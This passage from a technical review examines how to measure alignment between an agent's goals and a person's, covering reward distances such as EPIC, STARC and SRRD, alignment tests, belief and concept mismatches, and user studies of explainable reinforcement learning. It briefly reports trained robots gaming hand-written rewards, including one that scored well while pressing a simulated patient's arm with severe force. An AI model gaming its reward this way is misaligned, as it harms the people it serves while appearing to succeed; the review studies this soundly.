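| Stay at A | 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.09 | 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 | 4.5 − 0.9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 | −0.5 + 4 + 0.9 × (−4) = −0.1 |
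| B to G | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | −4 + 4 + 0 = 0 |

The corrected rewards are identical, so the distance is zero.

The penalised agent also loses 100 points for each step it waits at A. Its corrected reward for staying at A is −100.09, and the other three are the same as before. If we divide each agent's corrected rewards by their Euclidean length and halve the distance between the results, as Skalse and Abate do to keep it between 0 and 1, the penalised agent is 0.41 away from the plain one.

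The distance is this large because the two agents disagree about the alternatives, even though both would go straight to G. This disagreement matters because agents in training often fall short of the best policy. A policy that waits at A on 1% of its steps there and otherwise moves forward earns 0.90 under the plain reward and −0.11 under the penalised one. Waiting at B forever earns 0 under both. Training on the penalised reward could therefore replace the first policy with the second, losing almost everything the plain agent could earn.

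STARC's guarantees cover this kind of loss. Skalse and colleagues consider any two policies where the second is at least as good as the first by reward R₂, and ask how much R₁ loses in moving from the first to the second. They prove that

worst loss ≤ U × (best total by R₁ − worst total by R₁) × distance

and that some pair of policies loses at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants for a given environment. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, although two such distances can still rank the same candidates differently.

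Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC provides neither bound. Its existing upper bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when policies differ little in total reward. With a potential of 100 at B, for example, the shaped agent gains 90 points for entering B and loses 99 for entering G, but its best possible total from A is still 0.9. EPIC also lacks a lower bound, because two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above zero.

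Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can provide a lower bound on regret for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, no choice matters and regret is zero for any rewards. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance in one particular environment. It would put the robots whose rewards differed for the lift going to the wrong floor at distance zero, while EPIC would normally separate them. STARC's result is correct for the building as it is, but EPIC's gives some warning of what could happen if the lift became less reliable.

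The discount factor matters just as much. At 0.9, the distance between the plain and shaped agents is zero, but at 0.8 it is 0.77, which is larger than the distance between unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest using the environment in which the agent will be evaluated, which is sensible if that environment is known in advance.

### How well the distances predict results

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with value-adjusted levelling. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

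These environments had only 32 states, so the researchers could calculate the distances exactly. For a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate them from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward is equivalent to it and should have scored 0, but it scored 0.90. A reward that also favoured a second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order was right, but a score of 0.90 does not show that the shaped reward and the true reward are equivalent.

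Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to the amount of computation STARC requires. Value-adjusted levelling needs the value of every state under the fixed policy. In a large environment, this means training a neural network, which is the kind of work that measuring distance directly was meant to avoid.

They also address a problem that affects EPIC and DARD when data are scarce. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one square to another, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will take fewer than 400 of them. The missing steps distort the averages that should cancel the shaping. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped the same reward in 1,000 random ways and corrected it each time. EPIC always returned the same value when the data were complete. The standard deviation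 of its results was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over steps that follow the sample's pattern and adds four terms to cancel the remaining shaping. If nearly all the steps that fit that pattern are present, the upper bound on the remaining error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

Nyanhongo and colleagues then tried to identify agents by their rewards. They computed reward functions for agents that behaved differently and matched each new reward function to the closest known ones. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. They did not test STARC. For Montezuma's Revenge, they used data from human players and inferred the rewards by IRL. SRRD was right 70% to 72% of the time, and directly comparing the same rewards gave the right answer 68% of the time,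 so SRRD's correction helped only a little.

### A short test instead of a distance

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent may need only a yes or a no. Brown and colleagues propose a kind of driver's test, made up of a few choices that an agent will get right only if its values lead it to act as the principal would want. They start from the principal's reward and write down an inequality for each choice that the principal cares about. The parcel robot's principal, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, would take the short route, the lift and the fast corridor. A robot with weights D, B and E on delivery, breakage and battery use makes the same choices if

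- 3D + E > 5B (short route)
- 2D > 3E (lift)
- 4D > 3B (fast corridor)

If D isn't negative, the third inequality follows from the other two, so the test needs only two questions. The parcel robot, with equal weights, gets both wrong. A robot with weights of 20, 1 and 1 would make all three choices correctly, so it passes even though its weight on delivery is ten times the principal's.

In a small island world, where the agent should reach a goal quickly and stay out of the water, two questions were enough to verify any rational robot. Brown and colleagues also built tests for a driving simulator from the preferences of a simulated person. The best were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. This figure matters most for comparing an agent with a person, and it is too low to rely on for anything dangerous.

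The proofs assume a rational robot that shares the human's features. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular states, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time.

A test like the parcel robot's also covers only the building it was written for. Brown and colleagues prove that testing a robot in two specially designed environments is enough to verify its alignment, to within a chosen loss, in every environment with the same states and the same human reward. The number of environments needed to work out the robot's whole reward function, by contrast, grows with the number of states. But to use the two-environment test, the tester would have to know the human's reward exactly, be free to design any environment, and see everything the robot would do in it.

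### Measuring the distance to a person

All the distances require both rewards to cover the same states and actions. A human courier can carry a parcel up the stairs, but a robot on wheels can't, so a researcher comparing their rewards would have to leave the stairs out or guess what reward the robot would get for climbing them.

According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distances are particularly suitable when the data include the true rewards. People don't come with true rewards. A researcher has to infer them, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a very mild mistake in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error. The errors carry over to the comparison, because these distances obey the triangle inequality:

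distance (agent, person) ≤ distance (agent, inferred) + distance (inferred, person)

Suppose an agent's reward is 0.1 away from the inferred reward. If the researcher has the wrong discount factor, the inferred reward could be 0.5 away from the person's, and the agent's reward could be as far as 0.6 from the person's.

Using a hand-written reward in place of the person's doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can be at distance zero from that reward and still not want what the person wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used language models to write reward functions for simulated robots, then scored the trained robots by the benchmark's own hand-written reward. Nine of 67 policies for humanoids earned more than 75% of that reward, but two raters judged all nine unnatural. A humanoid programmed to hop backwards or rock in place could earn a similar score for walking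 or crawling. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

A small distance can also hide serious harm in a rare state, even when the sample includes that state. Suppose two corrected rewards agree on all but one step in 10,000, in which a robot blocks a fire exit, and they differ by ten standard deviations on that step. The Pearson distance between them is only about 0.05, less than for the harmless reward learned from preferences in the maze.

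Researchers should therefore report the distance for several samples of steps and several discount factors, and list the steps where the corrected rewards differ most. For the penalised agent, the distance of 0.41 shows only that something is wrong. From the list, readers could see that the problem is the reward for staying at A, where the two corrected values are −100.09 and −0.09.

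## Do the person and the agent share concepts and beliefs?

When we measure how far apart a person's goals and an agent's goals are, we assume that both describe the world in the same terms and expect the same results from the same actions. If they don't, we can mistake shared goals for different ones, or the reverse.

Suppose the parcel robot's principal has the same weights as the robot, but believes that the short route loses only 2 points to breakage, where the robot expects to lose 6. For this principal the short route is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points and the long route 4, so the principal asks for the short route, just like the principal who counts delivery double. An observer who assumes that everyone expects 6 points of breakage will infer that 3D + E is at least 5B, and wrongly conclude that the principal cares less about breakage, relative to the other two, than the robot does. If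 the robot's estimate of breakage is right, showing the principal the breakage records would resolve the disagreement, whereas retraining the robot with the inferred weights would make it break parcels that the principal wanted intact.

Choices alone can't separate the two explanations. Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With 10 states and 4 actions, an agent's choices supply 30 independent numbers, but its beliefs about where each action leads consist of 400 probabilities, and its rewards are also unknown. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This makes rewards easier to infer, but it assumes that the principal isn't misinformed.

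### When people are wrong about the robot

People also rely on their beliefs about a robot when they tell it what to do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea and expects it to use good leaves. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the robot has no reason to look further.

They write a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end. The person states some of these facts, but the true goal may contain more. The stated goal is misaligned if, in the robot's model of the world, some sequence of actions would make all the stated facts true but not all the facts in the true goal. Asking "Is that all you want?" would not help much, because people don't mention what they take for granted, like the water in the tea or the city centre in the example from Tulli and colleagues.

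Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm instead starts from a plan that the person thinks the robot could follow. Here the plan is to put a ladder next to the cupboard, climb it, fetch the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders. But the person expects the plan to achieve everything they want, so their goals must all be among the facts they think would be true when it ends.

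1. Simulate the plan in the person's model of the robot and list the facts that are true at the end, such as the use of good leaves and the use of the ladder.
2. Look for a plan that the robot can follow and that makes all of these facts true. If there is one, carry it out without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, estimate how likely each fact is to be part of the goal. Fetching a ladder is a wasteful way to make just any tea, so facts that would explain the detour get a higher probability.
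4. Ask about the facts one at a time, in order of how much each answer should reveal about whether the robot can achieve the goal. Stop when one plan covers everything the person has confirmed and everything still unasked, or when the person confirms something that the robot can't achieve.

The third step uses a version of the Boltzmann rule:

P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the person's plan − length of the shortest plan that includes the fact|)

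In the tea example, the algorithm asked an average of 4.2 out of 8 possible questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested it on 25 standard planning problems, hiding one fact from each goal. In 13 of them, the robot didn't need to ask any questions, while asking about every fact would have taken between 13 and 69 questions. In block-stacking puzzles, the algorithm avoided few questions, asking an average of 6.4 out of 7 in one case.

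These tests used simulated people who always answered correctly. The researchers gave them false beliefs by deleting some of the conditions that actions require and some of the facts that actions undo, so the simulated people only overestimated the robot. The algorithm also needs the person's beliefs as input, and finding those out is usually the hard part. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a similar task, but its prompts still supply the person's model.

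When a person and an agent have different beliefs, there can even be no reward function that suits both. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove this in *Expectation Alignment* with a simple example. One switch takes a robot to a safe state and another takes it to an unsafe one, but the supervisor confuses the two. Rewarding the switch that the supervisor believes is safe sends the robot to the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake.

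The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for arriving in the safe state would satisfy the supervisor and send the robot to the right place. This is a good reason to write goals as outcomes before comparing them. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly propose carrying over the person's expectations about which states the robot should reach or avoid. Their algorithm works out the possible expectations from a reward function that the person wrote, then asks about those that conflict. In five kinds of grid world, it asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions per problem on average. A simplified version of an older method, which looks for a single true reward and asks no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

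### How people simplify a problem

A person with access to all the facts about a problem may still plan with only some of them. Cognitive scientists call this simplified version of the problem a construal. According to the theory of value-guided construal, people leave out details to make the best use of limited attention.

An observer who ignores this can infer the wrong goal. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without having noticed it. An observer who assumes that they have noticed might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assumes that the person knew the true effects of actions, T. Rane and colleagues infer the reward function R together with T̃, the effects that the person had in mind when planning:

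P(R and T̃ given the path) ∝ P(path given R and T̃) × P(R and T̃)

They tested this in three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blocks stand in the way, and some have notches that a person can walk through. One simulated walker prefers pink but treats every block as solid. In one maze, it can reach pink by going around the blocks. In the other two, the only way to pink is through a notch, so it goes to yellow.

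Suppose that walkers who see a way to both goals go to the wrong one 5% of the time, and that either goal is equally likely to be the favourite. An observer who assumes that everyone sees the notches will conclude that this walker either prefers yellow and made one mistake or prefers pink and made two, and will be 95% confident that the walker prefers yellow. An observer who thinks that half of all walkers miss the notches will be 91% confident that the walker prefers pink, because someone who prefers pink and misses the notches would have made no mistakes.

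The algorithms behaved in the same way. The one that ignored construals was confidently wrong, and the joint one was right. Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people, of whom 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink. In three easier cases, 98% or 99% were right. People's judgments correlated more closely with the joint algorithm's (0.970) than with the other one's (0.757), although each correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and asked them whether each walker knew about the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for a construal when someone raises the possibility, but not that they would think of it themselves. The joint algorithm had similar help, because the researchers specified in advance what a walker might overlook.

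Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much the policies learned by the two methods can differ in total reward:

γ × (largest reward) × (largest difference between T and T̃) / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 90 times the difference between T and T̃. The values of two policies can differ by at most 20 points, so the bound no longer excludes any possible loss once T and T̃ differ by about 0.22. For a lift that either works or doesn't, this means misjudging its reliability by 11 percentage points.

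### When one side lacks a concept

A person can start noticing notches, but a robot may have no way to represent something its principal cares about. Suppose the principal who counts delivery double also dislikes noise, and the short route loses 4 points because it passes a nursery. The short route is now worth 9 and the long route 11, so the principal chooses the long route, as the robot does. A researcher who records only delivery, breakage and battery use would find that the robot's weights fit both the principal's choice and the robot's, and would report no difference. At night, when the nursery is empty, the principal would want the short route, but the robot would still take the long one.

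Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers and attribute many failures of robot learning to mismatches of this kind. People act on their own representation of a task, φ_H, while the robot interprets their behaviour through a different one, φ_R. Bobu and colleagues propose this measure of how well the two match:

alignment = −(smallest possible sum of ‖Fφ_R − φ_H‖²) − λ × (number of features in φ_R)

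The sum covers all situations, and F is a matrix that approximates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term penalises a robot that lacks a feature the person uses. The second penalises irrelevant features, which can lead a robot to learn accidental correlations, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the nursery example, the first term would be large unless noise happened to rise and fall with delivery, breakage or battery use.

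Few studies have measured alignment in this way. In one that Bobu and colleagues describe, a robot that learned features one at a time from people had a third of the error of a robot that used raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a method that lets people teach a robot the missing features before they teach it the reward.

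Sometimes translation works in only one direction. Suppose the robot records breakage on stairs and breakage at doors separately, while its principal thinks only of total breakage. Adding the robot's two numbers gives the principal's, so a researcher can write the principal's goal in the robot's terms. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls this kind of conversion a linear ontology translation. But no formula can recover the robot's two numbers from their total. If the robot's goal concerned only breakage on stairs, a researcher could not state it exactly in the principal's terms.

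The same problem can arise within a single agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to a model of the world that the agent no longer believes. Suppose the parcel robot's goal is to finish its round on time, but then a new system starts sending it parcels one by one. There are no rounds any more, so someone has to decide what the goal now means. The paper proposes a way to translate utility functions automatically, but the method is ad hoc and works only for certain kinds of model.

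It is unclear how often translation fails in practice. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularised the worry that two models can make the same predictions with completely different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that under certain conditions a concept in one model must have a counterpart in the other. They also argue that concepts converge in practice, since people understand each other's language and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. But their theorems assume that both models make the same predictions, so they don't cover a robot and a principal who expect different amounts of breakage.

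### Whose goals are the standard?

A robot that serves a whole building has many principals, who may want different things. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment in a group of people and AI agents as the probability that two randomly chosen members have conflicting goals. It scores each area of life separately. A pair's score is its degree of conflict, from 0 to 1, multiplied by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ measure how much each member cares about the area. The group's score is the average over all pairs.

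One of their examples has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the scores are:

| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.42 |

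The average for groceries is only 0.09, which makes the overall score 0.26. But if the recommender is supposed to act for the customer, the relevant number is 0.70.

The group's score also includes conflicts that no robot could resolve. Suppose five of a building's ten residents want parcels left at their doors, the other five want them left at the front desk, and all care as much as possible. The score is 0.56 without a robot. Adding a robot that sides with either half lowers the score to 0.55, even though five people will be unhappy with what it does. The measure is therefore better for describing a group than for judging an agent within it. Kierans and colleagues also leave open how to learn each member's goals.

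Another option is to split people's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did this for people's choices between answers from language models:

reward of an answer for user u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and the answer. V contains a few candidate reward directions, w̄ is the population's weight on each, and δ_u is how far user u's weights differ from the population's. The researchers fitted V, w̄ and δ_u with a Bradley-Terry model, then set every δ_u to zero to see how much the predictions depended on differences between users.

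Removing the personal terms made no detectable difference to prediction accuracy for 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, who made a median of 225 choices each. Accuracy changed by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The shared part alone predicted about 67% of choices, 3 points more than the existing reward model. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else. For 60 new people, personal terms based on five choices each lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and terms based on 50 choices each did not improve it.

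The method can find strong, simple personal preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with conflicting preferences, a user's own direction did 40 percentage points better than another user's. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when they planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data. If the real participants had been split this sharply along a single direction, the method would probably have detected the split.

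That is much weaker than showing that people want the same things. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the method could have missed personal preferences that are weaker or take another form. About a third of the choices in Community Alignment remain unexplained. Some may reflect personal goals that depend on the topic or that the 4,096 numbers don't capture, and others may be as unstable as answers to surveys. Even with the artificial users, the method matched only about half of them to their own preferences. A comparison between an agent and one person therefore shouldn't use the shared direction as that person's goal. People who made more choices also had more influence on the shared direction, so it isn't a neutral average of everyone's goals.

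### Telling beliefs, concepts and values apart

Suppose three principals all want the parcel robot to take the short route. The first has the robot's weights but expects 2 points of breakage instead of 6. The second also has the robot's weights and agrees about what will happen to every parcel, but doesn't count a dented box as broken, and dents make up 4 of the 6 points. The third counts delivery double. The first two both value the short route at 7 and the long one at 4, so watching them choose between these routes could never tell them apart. Three questions can:

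1. How many boxes will arrive dented, and how many with damaged contents?
2. Which of these parcels are broken? (The researcher shows the robot and the principal the same parcels.)
3. Which outcome is better, given a full description of when and in what condition the parcels arrive and how much battery power the trip uses?

| Principal | Expected damage | What counts as broken | Preferred outcome |
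|---|---|---|---|
| Expects less breakage | Differs from the robot's | Same | Long route's |
| Doesn't count dents | Same | Differs from the robot's | Short route's |
| Counts delivery double | Same | Same | Short route's |

The first principal agrees with the robot once the outcomes are clear, so their disagreement was about beliefs. Breakage records would show which of them is mistaken, but the answers don't. The second principal still disagrees. This principal gives dents no weight, which one could call a difference in values, but the designers should fix it by changing what the robot counts as breakage, without changing its weights.

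These questions don't cover things that nobody has thought to list. To find a missing concept, a researcher can offer two options that match on every listed feature. The parcel robot would be indifferent between two routes with the same delivery, breakage and battery points. If its principal consistently prefers the route that avoids the nursery, the list is incomplete. To check for a missed opportunity, like the notches in the maze, the researcher can point it out and see whether the person's choice changes.

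Behaviour can reveal beliefs when the goal is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that a server wants to win the game. A researcher could create a similar situation for the parcel robot's principal by awarding 3 points for choosing the short route and deducting points for breakage on the chosen route. If nothing else depended on the choice, a principal who expected to lose 2 points to breakage on the short route would take it, but one who expected to lose 6 would not.

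If there are several principals, the researcher needs to test each one separately. Suppose everyone in a building has the same reward weights as the robot, but half expect the short route to lose 2 points to breakage and half expect it to lose 6. The first half will ask for the short route and the second half for the long one. A reward fitted to their pooled choices would give the two routes equal value, though nobody in the building thinks they are equally good. If everyone accepted the same breakage records, they would all want the same route.

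## Can people identify an agent's goal from an explanation?

A researcher may extract the parcel robot's goal correctly, in terms that its principal shares, but the comparison still fails if the principal misunderstands the result. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) have run experiments on how well people understand such results, but they rarely ask participants about goals.

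Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 XRL papers, of which only 16 included user studies. They say most earlier studies asked people to predict an agent's next action. Newer studies often set similar tasks. *ReShap* (2026) asked people which action an Atari agent would take, and *CausalXRL* (2026) asked what would happen a few steps later in a strategy game. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked 70 people what in an agent's surroundings had caused an unexpected action. None of these tasks requires knowing the agent's goal. Someone who has always seen the parcel robot turn left at a junction can predict that it will do so again, without knowing whether it turns left to protect parcels or to save its battery.

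### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation. Reward bars chart the agent's component Q-values for each available action, and saliency maps highlight what most affects those values.

The researchers recruited 124 people with no training in AI, who watched an agent control a tank in a simple game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did along with the bars, the maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against four basic facts, including that the agent tried to maximise its score.

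Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage from saliency maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

Seeing both explanations also had drawbacks. At three of the 14 decisions, the people who had seen both made the worst predictions and those who had seen neither made the best. At one of these, one participant who had seen neither correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while another who had seen both tried to weigh several factors and chose the wrong target. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the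 experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps.

The bars did help participants predict one choice that most people found strange. The agent ignored an enemy tank threatening a friendly city because none of its six reward components was for tanks. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, and most of those who predicted correctly had seen the bars.

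### Ranking an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked about goals more directly. They trained agents with different rewards, then had people judge which of two rewards each agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged agents in a driving simulator called Highway and 159 judged agents in Ms. Pac-Man.

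Some participants saw reward bars and others saw short videos. The researchers chose the situations to show at random for half the groups and with HIGHLIGHTS for the other half. HIGHLIGHTS is a method for producing policy summaries, which convey an agent's overall behaviour through a handful of situations. It picks those where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap in Q-value between the best action and the worst (or the second best, in Ms. Pac-Man). It would rank the parcel robot's choice of route, with a gap of 1 point, below a choice where a mistake would lose 10.

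Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people who didn't see the bars. People still struggled to spot small differences in priority, such as when a driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or when a Ms. Pac-Man agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

| Correct answers | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
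|---|---|---|
| Bars, HIGHLIGHTS situations | 55% | 31% |
| Bars, random situations | 44% | 20% |
| Videos, HIGHLIGHTS situations | 26% | 30% |
| Videos, random situations | 18% | 12% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so no group did better than guessing on the ghosts.

One reason to be cautious about the benefit of the bars is that they can include rewards the agent will never collect, because the agents learned with HRA.

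The other reason is that "prioritises" is ambiguous. In Ms. Pac-Man, a normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost at least 20. The agent that weighted all of these equally still concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many. If there were 150 normal pills and four power pills, the normal pills would be worth 150 points in total and the power pills 20. Two people could agree about every reward and still disagree about what the agent prioritised, depending on whether they thought about one pill or all of them. Septon and colleagues determined the correct answers from each agent's Q-values and play. The reward bars displayed Q-values, so they almost showed the answers, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well.

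### Showing what would have happened otherwise

Reward bars show what an agent expects from an action but not what would happen after it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which adds those outcomes to a video. The simulator makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for a few more steps. Viewers see the real car and a red rectangle marking where it would have gone.

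The researchers tested COViz on three driving agents that had the same rewards as three agents in the Highway study. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first experiment and three in the second.

| Correct answers | First experiment (115 people) | Second experiment (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary alone | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

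The combination of COViz and reward bars was clearly best. Participants in the second experiment always saw it last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the result of the first experiment. It is less clear whether either explanation helped much on its own. If participants could answer that an agent was indifferent, as in the study by Septon and colleagues, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. If they had to pick one of two rewards, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only the combination would beat it. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward bars as better than random, which fits the 33% figure.

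Other researchers change the situation instead of the action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to alter an image of the game just enough to make the agent choose a different action. If Ms. Pac-Man takes a detour, but would go straight to a pill when the ghost is removed from the image, the ghost probably caused the detour.

One agent was trained on the game's usual rewards, which favour eating blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to stay alive. For each agent, 81 people saw five situations and chose, from a list of six, up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw only the original images identified the right object for an average of 0.8 of the three agents. The average was 1.18 with altered images from an older method and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL. This gain is substantial given that only 46% to 59%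 of GANterfactual-RL's images made the agents choose the intended action.

Better understanding of the agents didn't help people choose between them. The same participants chose which of two agents they would want to play for them, either to score points or to survive, and the altered images made no difference. The agent trained to survive lasted about 6,490 steps and scored 944 points on average, while the one trained on the usual rewards lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues point out that people often assume a longer life means more points. Similarly, a principal could identify the goals of two parcel robots correctly and still choose the worse one by misjudging what each goal would lead to in their building.

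### Choosing among four goals

Towers and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a situation with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation and rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood it.

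| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | |

The forecasts use temporal reward decomposition, a method from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024). It splits a Q-value by time step, whereas the reward bars in the earlier studies split it by component. In the paper's example, a drone can go down to collect several coins worth 1 point each or up to reach a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.52 for going down and 3.26 for going up. The temporal split shows that going down earns 0.95, 0.90,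 0.86 and 0.81 over four steps, while going up earns all of its reward in the last step. A split by component would show coins in one direction and treasure in the other, but not when the drone would collect them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* combines the two kinds of split.

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the forecasts therefore showed when rewards would arrive but not what the agent would be rewarded for. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right about 30% of the time.

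With the training videos, people were best at identifying the goal of the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst at identifying that of the agent that ate dots (40.5%), which they often mistook for the first agent. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. A map that highlights a ghost can't show whether the agent's goal is to eat it, avoid it or be caught by it, which are three of the four goals.

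People were also poor judges of their own answers. When they felt very confident after reading a description of the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Accuracy rose with confidence only for the training videos, from 31.2% when people felt unconfident to 60.3% when they felt very confident (leaving out five answers in the lowest category). People rated the descriptions almost as easy to understand as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the descriptions. Other studies found similar mismatches. In the second COViz experiment, for instance, 53% of people ranked the combination last, even though it gave them the most correct answers. Principals therefore need to be tested on whether they understand an explanation, even when they say they do.

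Towers and colleagues note that some participants found the survey confusing, that it had no attention checks after the opening questions, and that the agents sometimes played badly. These problems could have lowered all the scores, so the large gap between the videos and the other explanations is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Why the results differ

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) concluded that no comprehensive way of assessing people's understanding of rewards existed. Researchers still use different tasks, some of which are easier to guess than others. To adjust for this roughly, suppose that people either know an answer or guess at random. The share who know it is then

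(accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

| Study | Task | Best explanation | Correct | Guessing | Share who know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septon and colleagues | Compare two rewards | Reward bars | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| Amitai and colleagues | Compare two rewards | COViz and reward bars | 64% | 33% | 46% |
| Huber and colleagues | Pick the key object | Altered images | 55% | 10% | 50% |
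| Towers and colleagues (2025) | Pick one of four goals | Training videos | 53% | 25% | 37% |

The 60% is Huber and colleagues' summary of the reward bar result, and the guessing rate for COViz assumes that people could answer "indifferent". People also don't guess at random, since those who saw only the original images in Huber and colleagues' study scored 27%. Still, the adjusted figures are fairly close. Even with the best explanation in each study, people probably didn't know the answer at least half the time.

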